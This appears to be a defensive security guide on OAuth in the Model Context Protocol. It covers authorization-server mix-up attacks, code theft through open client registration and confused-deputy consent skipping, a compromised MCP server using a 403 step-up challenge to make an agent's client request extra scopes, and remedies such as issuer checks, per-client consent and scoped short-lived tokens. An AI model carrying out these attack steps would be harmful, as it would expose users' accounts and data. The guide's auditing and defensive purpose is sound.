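Under SEP-2352, a numbered proposal for changing the specification, clients MUST store credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them, MUST NOT use them with any other, and MUST register again when the authorization server changes, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. The discovery page applies the same separation to tokens.

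The client should store and look up each credential under the issuer that passed step 3. If it used an unchecked issuer, an attacker could use Variant B to retrieve the genuine service's secret.

In Variant A, the client finds no stored secret under `login.attacker.example`, so the real secret stays safe. The user's account may still be at risk if the client uses a Client ID Metadata Document, because that method needs no secret.

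### 5. Require S256 PKCE and HTTPS

Before opening the browser, the client must check that the metadata includes `code_challenge_methods_supported`. If the field is missing, the Model Context Protocol's security page requires the client to stop, even though the OpenID Connect standard doesn't define the field. The client must use S256, the hashed form of the challenge, whenever it technically can. The older "plain" method sends the verifier itself through the browser, where a thief could copy it along with the code.

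Every authorization server endpoint must use HTTPS, and the callback address must use HTTPS or `localhost`. The client SHOULD discard any response whose `state` value is missing or wrong.

These rules have no effect on the three variants, because the attacker can advertise S256 and obtain a valid HTTPS certificate.

### 6. Record the issuer before opening the browser

The client MUST save the checked issuer in the same record as the PKCE verifier and `state`. If it looks up the authorization server only after the user returns, a malicious MCP server can point it to the genuine service before login and the attacker's afterwards.

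*feat(client,core): RFC 9207 iss parameter validation on authorization responses (SEP-2468)* (mattzcarey, 2026), a June draft for the TypeScript SDK, accepts a second lookup as a weaker fallback because the response must still name the service that is about to receive the code. This works only if the response names an issuer. A client that saved the original issuer can detect the switch whether or not the response names one.

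### 7. Check the issuer in the response

RFC 9207 defines the `iss` parameter, in which an authorization server returns its issuer with the authorization code. A server that sends it must set `authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported` to true in its metadata. Before sending the code anywhere, the client MUST apply these rules from the Model Context Protocol authorization page:

| Metadata advertises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | Client's action |
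|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

After undoing the URL encoding, the client compares the two issuer strings exactly. It must not change letter case, remove a default port or ignore a trailing slash. If the issuers differ in an error response, the client must not display or act on the error text, because the attacker may have written it.

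The third row is more lenient than RFC 9207, which recommends discarding an `iss` that the metadata didn't advertise. Lauber (2026) explains in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* that login services often start sending the parameter before they update their metadata. Accepting a value that matches the recorded issuer is safe because the client has already validated that issuer.

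That row is also the one that can stop Variant A. The attacker writes the metadata and can leave out the advertisement to keep the second row from applying. If the genuine service sends `iss`, the client compares `login.example.net` with `login.attacker.example` and rejects the response. If the genuine service doesn't send it, the client continues under the fourth row, and the attacker receives the code and verifier.

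### 8. Refuse redirects when sending the token request

Even the correct token endpoint can redirect the client to the wrong host. According to GitLab's advisory page, the Python SDK had a redirect flaw in its main transport, and its OAuth providers also followed redirects on their own. When the client sends a code, a secret or a refresh token, it should refuse any redirect to another origin.

### The three variants against the checks

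| Check | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed issuer, used to build the metadata address | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Restrictions on discovery | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Issuer in the metadata | No effect | Stops it | Stops it only if the attacker lists the genuine issuer |
| Credentials stored by issuer | Protects a stored secret, but not a code issued to a public client ID | Works only with the metadata check | Stops it if the client knows who issued the secret |
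| S256 PKCE and HTTPS | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| `iss` in the response | Stops it if the genuine service sends `iss` | No effect | Doesn't apply |

Variant C has no browser step and therefore no authorization response. An attacker who lists their own issuer passes the metadata check, and no later check can expose them, so the client needs to know the issuer beforehand.

A client that signs with a private key should also use the issuer as the JWT's audience. IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2025), a draft from the body that publishes the OAuth standards, describes an attacker whose metadata lists the attacker's own issuer but an honest service's token endpoint. This metadata passes step 3, and a client that copies the audience from the token endpoint field then creates a JWT for the attacker's service that names the honest service as its audience.

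### Why authorization servers only SHOULD send the issuer

OAuth clients can also defend against mix-up attacks by using a separate callback address for each authorization server. Lauber rejected this for MCP because a Client ID Metadata Document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server a user might encounter. Dynamic Client Registration makes separate addresses possible but burdensome to operate, so `iss` was the remaining option.

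Many authorization servers don't send the `iss` parameter yet. If clients rejected every response without it, users of those servers could no longer sign in. SEP-2468, Lauber's proposal, therefore requires clients to check any `iss` they receive but only recommends that authorization servers send it. Existing clients can ignore the parameter, so a server can add it without breaking them.

Some newer software already sends `iss` by default. Duende Software (2026) tells operators of its IdentityServer product to confirm that the setting is still on. The authorization server bundled with the TypeScript SDK also sends and advertises `iss` unless a developer changes the default, according to Model Context Protocol's *auth/provider*.

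According to the specification, a future revision is expected to change SHOULD to MUST for authorization servers. This would close the gap in Variant A for services that comply. To close it for the rest, clients would also have to reject responses without `iss`, regardless of what the metadata advertises, and revision 2026-07-28 leaves that decision to the later revision. The client requirement matters more because an attacker can target a login service that has never adopted MCP's rules, as long as the service recognises the client's ID. The change would not affect Variant C.

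### The proposal to keep all endpoints on one origin

Under Belt's proposal, a client would reject metadata unless every endpoint has the same scheme, host and port as the issuer. The client would therefore reject Google's metadata, because Google's issuer and login page are at `accounts.google.com` but its token endpoint is at `oauth2.googleapis.com`.

The rule is also easy to evade in Variant A. The attacker can list a login page on `login.attacker.example` that immediately forwards the browser to the genuine one. All the listed endpoints then share an origin, and the user still logs in at the right address. In Variant C, the attacker needs no login page and can put everything on one host. The rule catches Variant B, but so does the metadata comparison, which works with Google.

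For a few known providers, a developer can get stronger protection by storing the exact endpoint addresses in the client's configuration.

### What the main SDKs enforce

Version 2 of the TypeScript SDK performs most of these checks. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authenticate a user with OAuth*, it checks the issuer in the metadata and validates `iss` before exchanging the code, but leaves the `state` comparison to the application. Model Context Protocol's *client/authErrors*, part of the beta documentation, also lists errors for an authorization server that changes during sign-in and for a token endpoint that neither uses HTTPS nor runs on the local machine.

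The SDK marks stored credentials with their issuer, and Model Context Protocol's *client/auth* lets a developer supply discovery results from configuration. The same page documents `skipIssuerMetadataValidation`, which turns off the metadata comparison for services known to publish the wrong issuer. This option is off by default, and an auditor should search for it because turning it on exposes the client to Variant B again.

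The application can also accidentally bypass the `iss` check. The SDK doesn't see the callback, so the application must pass it on. An early version of mattzcarey's draft rejected calls without `iss` when the login service advertised support for it. This broke existing applications, so the draft then skipped the check for them. According to the current documentation, the SDK now rejects such calls. But the attacker in Variant A doesn't advertise support, so the rejection doesn't apply. An application that passes only the code can therefore lose it to the attacker, even when the genuine service sent `iss`. Passing the whole callback query to `finishAuth` avoids this.

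Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026) compared clients on 31 July and marked only this version "yes" for validating `iss`. Version 2.0.0 still had the credential theft flaw disclosed in September, because an `iss` check can't detect a false issuer in the metadata. Python clients therefore need a version that fixes the flaw and, for machine-to-machine sign-in, the `issuer=` setting.

Lauber also lists a Go implementation that records the issuer before the redirect and compares any `iss` it receives with that record. The Java SDK has no OAuth support of its own. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Tests* explains that the SDK provides hooks for other libraries, such as Spring's, so an auditor of a Java client needs to examine the library that client uses.

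### Tests for an auditor

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a conformance tool that starts a test server, runs the client against it and checks the messages:

```
npx @modelcontextprotocol/conformance client --command "<client-command>" --suite auth
```

*feat(sep-2468): cover the remaining untested traceability rows* (pcarleton, 2026) added two tests, one for a false issuer and one for an `iss` that differs only by a trailing slash. A deliberately faulty client that normalized URLs before comparing them passed all 14 checks in an existing `iss` test and failed only the new trailing-slash test.

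A passing result can be misleading if the project has a list of expected failures. The test run for mattzcarey's draft passed while the `iss` tests were on such a list, so an auditor should also read the list. The suite doesn't test whether an authorization server sends `iss`, but the auditor can check by signing in through each server and looking for `iss` in the callback URL.

The following tests cover the whole procedure. They should use dummy credentials and servers that the auditor controls.

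| What the test servers do | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Metadata lists a different issuer from the one the client looked up | The client opens no browser and contacts none of the listed endpoints |
| Metadata doesn't advertise `iss`, but the response contains another service's issuer | No token request |
| Metadata advertises `iss`, but the response omits it | No token request |
| Metadata doesn't advertise `iss`, and the response omits it | The client continues, as revision 2026-07-28 allows; a client with a different fixed issuer should already have stopped |
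| `iss` has an extra slash at the end | No token request |
| An error response contains the wrong issuer and a message for the user | The client doesn't display the message |
| The MCP server names another authorization server while the user is logging in | The second authorization server receives no code or verifier |
| The MCP server names another authorization server after the client has registered | The client registers again, or reports an error if a developer supplied the credentials; the old secret never reaches the new server |
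| A machine-to-machine client connects to a server that names an unexpected issuer | The unexpected server receives no secret or JWT |
| Metadata omits `code_challenge_methods_supported` | The client stops before opening the browser |
| The token endpoint uses plain HTTP on another machine | No token request |
| A discovery address is internal, or redirects to an internal address | The internal test server receives no request |
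| The token endpoint returns a 307 redirect to another host | The other host receives nothing |

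## How outsiders steal authorization codes from honest servers

An honest MCP server can also expose its users' accounts if an outsider finds a weakness in its sign-in. The outsider starts a sign-in, tricks the victim into finishing it, and has the authorization code sent to an address the outsider controls. They don't need to control the server, the login service or the victim's computer.

The client checks described earlier don't help, because the client that requests the code belongs to the attacker. Only the operators of the MCP server and its login service can prevent these attacks.

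### A login link that sends the code to the attacker

Suppose an honest document server uses the login service `https://login.example.net`, which supports Dynamic Client Registration. Anyone can register a client there, because the service must accept applications it has never encountered before. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker registers a client under the name of a well-known AI application, with the callback address `https://collect.attacker.example/cb`. The service returns a valid client ID.
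2. The attacker creates a PKCE verifier and challenge, then builds a login link containing the challenge, the new client ID and the callback address.
3. The attacker sends the link to the victim, perhaps in an email about reconnecting a tool.
4. The victim opens the genuine login page, sees the name of the well-known application and approves the request.
5. The service redirects the victim's browser to the attacker's address with the authorization code attached.
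6. The attacker exchanges the code and verifier for an access token to the victim's account.

PKCE doesn't stop this attack because the attacker created the verifier. Checking the callback address doesn't stop it either, because the address matches the registered one exactly. The attacker also chose the application's name, so the victim's only clue is the callback address, if the approval page displays it.

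Coroot, a monitoring tool, had this flaw in versions 1.20.2 to 1.24.5. OSV's *Coroot 1.20.2 through 1.24.5 Unvalidated Redirect URI* (2026) reports that its registration address accepted any correctly formed callback from anyone (CVE-2026-79786, severity 7.0). The problem also affects large services. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026) reports that the security firm Salt Labs found separate weaknesses at an unnamed social platform, payments company and cloud collaboration service.

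Even a victim who refuses the request may end up on the attacker's site. In n8n, a workflow automation tool, clicking "Deny" sent the user to whatever callback address the client had registered, according to Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow*. The attacker gets no code this way, but can show a fake login page to a user who has just left a real one. IETF's *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors* quotes a passage from the OAuth security standard explaining that an attacker can get a similar redirect by deliberately putting an error in the login request.

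### A server that becomes a confused deputy

Many MCP servers provide access to an existing service, such as payments or storage. That service's own authorization server often doesn't support Dynamic Client Registration. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* found that only 27 of 660 authorization servers (4%) supported it. The MCP server's operator therefore registers with the service once, by hand, and runs a second authorization server for MCP clients.

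Signing in then takes two hops. The user's MCP client signs in to the MCP server, which in turn signs in to the provider. The provider sees the same client ID, say `docs-proxy`, whichever MCP client started the process. An attacker can exploit this shared ID:

1. The victim connects their own AI application to the MCP server and approves `docs-proxy` on the provider's page. The provider remembers the approval, usually with a browser cookie.
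2. The attacker registers a client with the MCP server, using the attacker's callback address, and sends the victim a login link.
3. The victim clicks the link. The MCP server forwards the browser to the provider as `docs-proxy`, and the provider skips its approval page because the victim has approved that ID before.
4. The provider returns a code to the MCP server, which exchanges it for a token to the victim's account at the provider.
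5. The MCP server issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's callback address.
6. The attacker exchanges this code for an MCP access token and calls the server's tools as the victim.

The MCP server holds the provider's token and uses it on the attacker's behalf, which makes the server a confused deputy. The attacker never receives the token. This attack only requires the victim to click a link, whereas the one in the previous section also requires the victim's approval.

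The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists four conditions that must all hold for this attack to work: the server uses one fixed client ID with the provider, it lets MCP clients register dynamically, the provider remembers the user's consent, and the server doesn't run its own consent step for each client. The last condition is the easiest for the operator to change.

### When the attacker gives the consent

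Adding a consent page to the MCP server isn't enough by itself. Obsidian found that an attacker could start a sign-in, approve their own client on that page, and stop before following the redirect to the provider. The attacker could then send the redirect address to the victim, whose browser would go straight to the provider, skipping the consent page.

Square's MCP server, which gave access to merchants' transactions and bank account details, had this flaw. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security needed only one click from a user who had connected to the server before to get a token with all the permissions that user had granted. Square responded by restricting the callback addresses that new clients could register, but attackers could still use clients registered before the fix.

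Another company, which Obsidian didn't name, had no consent page. Its server sent the provider a `state` value that contained the MCP client's callback address and wasn't protected from changes. An attacker could insert their own address there without registering a client. Obsidian reported its findings in July and August 2025 and says the vendors fixed the flaws in late September.

The Python framework FastMCP had both forms of the consent-skipping flaw. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025, GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx) describes a server that used Microsoft's Entra ID for login. Entra ID stored the user's consent to the server's shared client ID, so an attacker's client could get an authorization code without any prompt. The advisory covers versions before 2.13.0.

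Five months later, GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-27124, which affects versions before 3.2.0. By then FastMCP asked for consent, but it didn't check that the browser returning from the provider was the one that had given consent. The attacker could approve their own client and pass the next link to the victim, as at Square. The tester confirmed the attack only with GitHub logins, but all of FastMCP's login integrations shared the faulty code, so any provider that skips repeat consent would expose users too.

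According to the advisory, skipping a repeat consent page is not a flaw in the provider. This is fair, because the provider receives only the shared ID and cannot detect that a different MCP client is behind the request.

### How common these flaws are

The best evidence comes from a May 2026 study in which Zhou and colleagues narrowed 28,715 candidate addresses to the 7,973 live servers mentioned earlier. Of those servers, 40.55% required no authentication. In *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, Aleinikov (2026) later reported the same for 53% of 8,774 remote servers. The two counts used different sources, so they don't show that the share is growing.

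For the detailed tests, the researchers took the 1,118 servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration and removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and servers behind company access controls, which left 119. They connected to each one with VS Code's Copilot and recorded the sign-in. Their software checked the recorded traffic for flaws, then sent altered requests to test whether the server would accept them. It raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand.

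All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw:

| What the server or its login service did wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Let an anonymous client register any callback address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Accepted a sign-in without PKCE, or with the weak "plain" method | 81 (68.1%) |
| Didn't show the callback address on the approval page | 72 (60.5%) |
| Accepted a callback address that didn't match the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
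| Accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Required PKCE from the MCP client but didn't use it with the provider | 12 (10.1%) |
| Put a callback address in `state` without protecting it | 7 (5.9%) |
| Accepted the same authorization code twice | 6 (5.0%) |
| Used a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 (2.5%) |

These counts add up to 335, but the paper's stated total is 325. Either way, the average is just under three flaws per server.

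The most dangerous combination is a login service that accepts any callback address and hides it from the user. The study doesn't report how many servers did both, but 114 of the 119 did one and 72 did the other, so at least 67 must have done both. On those servers, the approval page would not have shown a victim of the login-link attack that the code was going to the wrong place.

One of the paper's case studies is a server that let AI tools create, read, change and delete a user's documents. Its login service didn't check the callback address properly and didn't require PKCE. An attacker could take a normal login link, replace the callback address with their own, and delete the PKCE challenge. If the victim approved the login, the attacker would receive the code and could exchange it without a verifier. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-69898.

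Checking the callback address would have stopped this attack. The paper attributes the attack partly to the missing PKCE requirement, but the attacker wrote the link and could have included their own challenge if the service had required PKCE.

The finding that every server had a flaw covers only servers with open registration, and accepting an unknown client's callback address is close to what open registration means. Seven of the nine CVE numbers the team obtained were for open registration of callback addresses. The other 1,310 OAuth servers didn't advertise open registration and may do better or worse. The search engines the team used could also have missed servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks. The researchers stopped before taking over any real user's account, so a confirmed flaw means a server accepted a request it should have refused.

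### What the server's operator should do

An operator who uses a separate login service needs to confirm that the service follows the steps on callback addresses, codes and PKCE. The steps on consent and `state` apply to MCP servers that sign in to another provider under a shared client ID. Unless noted otherwise, the requirements come from the Model Context Protocol specification, revision 2026-07-28, and its security guidance.

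1. Restrict the callback addresses that clients can register. Obsidian Security saw this work well on real servers, which accepted only `localhost`, the private address schemes of known applications (such as `cursor://`) and approved domains. Apply the restriction to old registrations too, to avoid Square's mistake.

A fixed list of callback addresses excludes web applications the operator hasn't heard of. *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click* (Blanco, 2026) describes how Stream Vessel avoids this problem. Each user can approve up to ten callback addresses for their own account, and the service checks the address after the user has logged in.

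2. Match the callback address exactly. The authorization server MUST compare the address in each login request with the registered one, without wildcards or patterns. Of the 28 servers that failed this test in the study, 15 accepted a completely different domain. A shared library can spread the error to many servers: INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025) describes an OAuth library from Cloudflare that didn't check the address correctly.

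3. Ask for consent for each client. Before forwarding a user to the provider, the MCP server MUST check whether that user has approved this particular client ID. Approval of one client must not count for another.

4. Show where the code will go. The consent page MUST name the client, list the permissions it wants from the provider and display its registered callback address. It must also prevent other sites from embedding it in a frame, where an attacker could disguise the approval button.

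5. Tie `state` to the browser that gave consent. After the user approves, the server generates a random `state` value, stores it and sets a matching cookie in that browser. When the browser returns from the provider, the server MUST compare the two and reject the request if they differ. If an attacker approves their own client and sends the victim the next link, the victim's browser won't have the cookie.

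The server must not set this cookie before the user approves, or an attacker could bypass the consent page. Each `state` value should work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes. The server should store the callback address in its records, where nobody can edit it, rather than inside `state`.

The cookie's name MUST begin with `__Host-`, which makes browsers refuse a cookie set by another subdomain. Obsidian showed why this is needed by simulating an attack on Wix's MCP server, in which an attacker who had taken over a Wix subdomain used it to plant their own cookie in the victim's browser, and the `state` check passed.

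6. Accept each authorization code only once. If a code leaks through a browser history or a log after the client has used it, it should be worthless.

7. Require PKCE on both hops. The authorization server should refuse any login request without an S256 challenge, and the MCP server should send its own challenge when it signs in to the provider. PKCE can't replace the other steps, because it doesn't protect a victim who finishes a sign-in that the attacker started.

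### What Client ID Metadata Documents change

With Dynamic Client Registration, the login service has to take the client's word for its name and callback address. Revision 2026-07-28 deprecates the method in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, compares the two:

| | Dynamic Client Registration | Client ID Metadata Documents |
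|---|---|---|
| Source of the name and callback addresses | Whatever the client submits | A file on the application maker's domain |
| Client ID | A new one from each login service | The same web address everywhere |
| Records at the login service | One for each registration, with no reliable way to tell which are still needed | None, though the service may keep a temporary copy of the file |
| Approval by a company's administrator | Nearly impossible in advance, because the ID doesn't exist until an employee runs the application | The administrator approves the web address once |
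| Replacing a signing key | The application maker must coordinate with the login service | The application maker updates the file |

The new method prevents an attacker from attaching their own callback address to a well-known application's ID. The login service reads the permitted addresses from the application maker's file and MUST reject any others. To use a different address, the attacker has to publish a file on their own domain.

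An attacker can still put any name in that file. For example, an attacker imitating `acme.com` could register `acme-login.com` and publish a convincing file there. The login service can now block that domain or warn the user that it is new, but a service that accepts every domain without further checks gains little protection against impersonation.

A server with a shared client ID also needs its own consent page when clients identify themselves with metadata files. The specification's rule on consent for each client mentions only dynamically registered clients, but an attacker's metadata file can list the attacker's callback address, as a registration can. If the server forwards that client to the provider without asking the user, the user's earlier consent, which the provider remembers, still applies.

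The method also creates a risk for the login service, which must fetch a file from an address that an unknown client supplies. Like clients during discovery, the service needs protection against addresses that point to internal systems. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the proposal that brought the method into MCP, recommends fetching the file only after the user has logged in.

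Operators will have to deal with both Dynamic Client Registration and metadata documents for some time. When Obsidian tested 78 MCP authorization servers, only three supported metadata documents. The project's deprecation policy requires at least twelve months' notice, so Dynamic Client Registration should remain in the specification until at least July 2027.

### Why `localhost` callbacks remain exposed

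Any program on the user's machine can listen at the `localhost` address where a desktop application receives its authorization code. A malicious program can start a sign-in with a genuine application's public client ID, listen on the application's usual port, and collect the code when the user approves.

The login service reads the correct metadata file, and the user sees the correct name. Showing the user the callback address doesn't help, because the genuine application also uses `localhost`. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that metadata documents don't solve this problem and carry the same risk as Dynamic Client Registration.

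This attack is harder to carry out than one that only requires sending a link, because the victim has to run the attacker's program. Under revision 2026-07-28, authorization servers SHOULD show an extra warning for clients that use only `localhost` addresses. The warning may make users question a sign-in they didn't start, but they will also see it every time they connect a legitimate desktop application.

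A stronger defence is for the application maker to run an online service that confirms the application's identity. A Model Context Protocol blog post describes a possible design where the user logs in to the maker's service, which issues a short-lived signed statement for the application to present to the authorization server. A malicious program would then have to get past the maker's login as well. Carleton and Parecki warn that it might still do so by relaying its requests to the genuine signing service.

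Phones can offer more protection because the operating system can verify an application and link it to its maker's domain. Parecki notes that desktop systems currently do neither. Desktop applications can use DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a key held by the client, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But DPoP doesn't prevent this impersonation, because a malicious program that starts the sign-in can supply its own key.

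## How to scope a credential for each tool

Once a thief has a working credential, sign-in checks no longer help. The damage then depends on which accounts and data the credential gives access to, and which actions it allows.

Suppose an agent has five tools, each on its own MCP server. Each service behind them offers permission to read, write and delete, which makes 15 permissions in all. The agent's work needs only seven:

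| Tool | Permissions the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Documents | Read |
| Mail | Read |
| Calendar | Read, write |
| Customer database | Read |
| Code host | Read, write |

### A separate credential

If the five tools share one token, all five servers receive it, and an intruder in the weakest server can use the other four services too. With separate tokens, the intruder can use only that server's service. The owner can also revoke one token without breaking the other tools.

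Under revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol specification, a client MUST NOT send a server any token except one issued by that server's authorization server. If two servers share an authorization server, this rule doesn't stop a client from sending one server's token to the other, so the token's audience (the server it is meant for) also matters. The rule doesn't cover API keys either. A user can paste the same key into five configurations, so the developer should create a separate key for each tool wherever the service allows it.

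One MCP server often offers many functions, and a token for that server works for every function the token's scopes permit. An operator can give a dangerous function, such as deleting records, a separate credential by moving the function to a server with its own address.

### The audience

The `resource` parameter, defined in RFC 8707, lets the authorization server restrict a token to one MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for any other.

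When requesting a token, the client should give the most specific server address it can. If a mail server runs at `https://tools.example.com/mail` and a notes server at `https://tools.example.com/notes`, a token issued for `https://tools.example.com` might work at both.

Audience checks stop an intruder in the documents server from using that server's token at the mail service, but anyone who holds the token can still use it at the documents server. The checks also conflict with token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service, and the revision forbids passthrough.

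Support is uneven, as the FastMCP and TypeScript flaws described earlier show. An operator can test an MCP server by sending it a valid token that the same login service issued for a different server and checking that it responds with a 401.

### How the client chooses permissions

The scopes a client requests depend largely on the server. At the first sign-in, the client SHOULD request the scopes in the server's 401 response. If the response lists none, the client SHOULD request every scope in the `scopes_supported` field of the server's metadata. If that field is missing too, the client omits the `scope` parameter, and the authorization server determines the scopes.

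In the MCP specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the scopes needed for basic functions. However, an operator could easily misread the name and list every scope the server supports, and a client that falls back on the field would then request all of them.

If the client later attempts something its token doesn't allow, the server SHOULD answer with status 403 and the missing scopes. The client adds these to the scopes it requested before, asks for a new token and tries again. The specification calls this step-up authorization.

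An attacker who controls the documents server can abuse the procedure. The agent asks to read a file, which its token already allows, and the server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="documents:read documents:delete mail:read",
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

As at the first sign-in, the client must treat the list of scopes in the challenge as authoritative. It can't detect excess scopes by comparing the list with `scopes_supported`, because the specification allows a challenge to include scopes that field doesn't list. This time, the genuine approval page appears in the middle of a task that the user wants finished.

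The attacker's gain depends on which services accept the new token. If only the documents server accepts it, the extra scopes add little, because the attacker already controls that server. They add far more if the login service ignores the `resource` parameter, since the mail service might then accept the token. They also help the attacker if the documents server relies on the user's scopes when it requests its own access to another service. Anyone who later copies the token from the client also gets the extra scopes.

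### Why clients keep old scopes

Adding scopes instead of replacing them improves usability. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server that followed the security guidance and asked only for the scope each operation needed. The client replaced its old scopes with the new ones, so it lost one permission when it gained another and kept asking for authorization in an endless loop. At the time, the specification had no rule on whether clients should merge or replace scopes. Revision 2026-07-28 makes clients responsible for merging them, which the Agentic AI Foundation connects to long tasks that need more privileges as they go on.

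Some clients don't handle step-up well. A user of the coding agent Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor displayed the error but gave no way to approve the extra scope within the session. Operators whose users have such clients have a reason to request every scope at the start. On the server side, SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* that the official TypeScript SDK let developers declare the scopes each tool needs, so that the SDK checks them before the tool runs.

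Merging has a cost that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measured in a simulation. They replayed 12 scripted workflows of four to seven steps under different rules for granting permissions:

| Rule | Excess over the whole workflow | Permissions still usable at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grant everything the task needs at the start | 26 | 5.5 |
| Grant each permission when a step first needs it, and keep it | 13 | 5.5 |
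| Withdraw each permission after its step | 0 | 0 |

The middle column adds up the unneeded permissions at each step, averaged over the workflows. Granting permissions on demand halved this total but left as much authority at the end as granting everything at once. The last rule relied on an answer key that a real client wouldn't have, so its zeros are a best case. The study excluded credential theft, but a thief who copied the token at the end of a task would get the same leftover authority.

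The revision has no matching procedure for giving up a scope. However, OAuth lets a client use a refresh token to request an access token with fewer scopes than the user approved, without asking the user again. The client could then keep the refresh token, which retains the full approval, and send the server an access token with only the scopes that the current call needs.

### What a client-side ceiling would add

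A ceiling is a list, stored in the host, of the most that a client may ever request for one server. If P is the set of scopes the client requested before, C the set in the server's challenge and L the ceiling, the client continues only if

P ∪ C ⊆ L

A client with a ceiling of `documents:read` and `documents:write` would refuse the malicious challenge above, because two of the three requested scopes are outside that list. It could then show the user or an administrator which permissions the server requested and why the client refused.

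The revision allows a ceiling but doesn't require one, because a client may handle a scope error in "other, appropriate ways", and a client with no user present may abort. The ceiling has to come from a source the server can't change, such as the company's approval record.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to a coding agent's tools. The agent's host limits its authority for the whole task before it reads any repository text or tool output, and sub-agents can only receive authority within that limit. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a ceiling for each role, a classifier that chooses permissions for the task, and a list of forbidden combinations.

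A ceiling on scopes can't stop a compromised server from requesting every scope the list allows. It is also hard to set for a tool the user has just found, because the host has no information about which scopes the tool needs. Allowing only read scopes until the user chooses otherwise would be a reasonable default.

### The lifetime

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, the average time left is half its lifetime, which is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and 5 minutes for a 10-minute token.

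This calculation assumes the thief copies one token and leaves. A thief who stays inside the MCP server receives each new token when the client starts using it. If the intrusion lasts 30 days and the agent works around the clock, the thief collects 720 hourly tokens and never loses access. Expiry ends the thief's access only after the operator removes them from the server, and the newest stolen token then lasts another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most.

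Short lifetimes usually require a refresh token, or the user would have to sign in every hour. A client may request a refresh token by adding the `offline_access` scope if the authorization server advertises it. An MCP server SHOULD NOT request this scope, because it doesn't need the client to have a refresh token. The authorization server ultimately decides whether to issue one, and the Model Context Protocol proposal behind these rules warns that a malicious client could claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lived access.

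According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". Developers should set an expiry date when they create a key, if the service allows it.

### Binding the token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define how DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties a token to the client's key:

1. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
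2. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With every request, the client sends a new signed statement that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token.
4. The server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token.

DPoP stops a thief who copied only the token. It also keeps a dishonest server from using the token elsewhere, because the signed statement names that server's address. According to IETF's *OAuth DPoP* (2022), applications installed on a user's device are well placed to benefit, and DPoP can also protect the refresh tokens of clients without a secret. DPoP doesn't help if malware on the user's machine can use the private key.

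DPoP is slightly weaker with MCP because its signature doesn't cover the request body and MCP sends every message as a POST to the same address. Someone who intercepts a token and a fresh statement could therefore attach them to a different tool call. To prevent this, the server should accept each statement's ID only once.

Mutual TLS, defined in RFC 8705, uses a certificate instead. The client presents the certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the server checks that the certificate matches the token. This works well for automated clients that a company runs itself, but it is awkward in browsers, and any proxy that ends the encrypted connection has to pass the certificate on to the server.

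Neither standard is on the list in revision 2026-07-28, and the revision's examples all use bearer tokens. Early in 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog listed DPoP among proposals still in review. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026), published on 22 August, includes plans to finish the DPoP specification and get it widely adopted. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) dates the general standard to September 2023, so MCP is catching up with the rest of OAuth. For now, a developer can rely on key binding only if they control the client, the MCP server and the authorization server.

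### What a theft opens in the five-tool example

The broad token in this comparison has all 15 permissions, and every service accepts it. In each row, a thief copies one token once, at a random moment.

| Arrangement | Services opened | Permissions opened | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad 60-minute token | 5 | 15 | 30 minutes |
| Five tokens, each with every permission for its service | 1 | 3 | 30 minutes |
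| Five tokens with only the permissions needed | 1 | 1 or 2 (mean 1.4) | 30 minutes |
| The same five tokens with a 10-minute lifetime | 1 | 1 or 2 (mean 1.4) | 5 minutes |

Separating the tokens accounts for most of the improvement, cutting the loss from 15 permissions to 3. Removing unneeded permissions halves the remaining loss, and in three of the five cases it leaves the thief with only read access.

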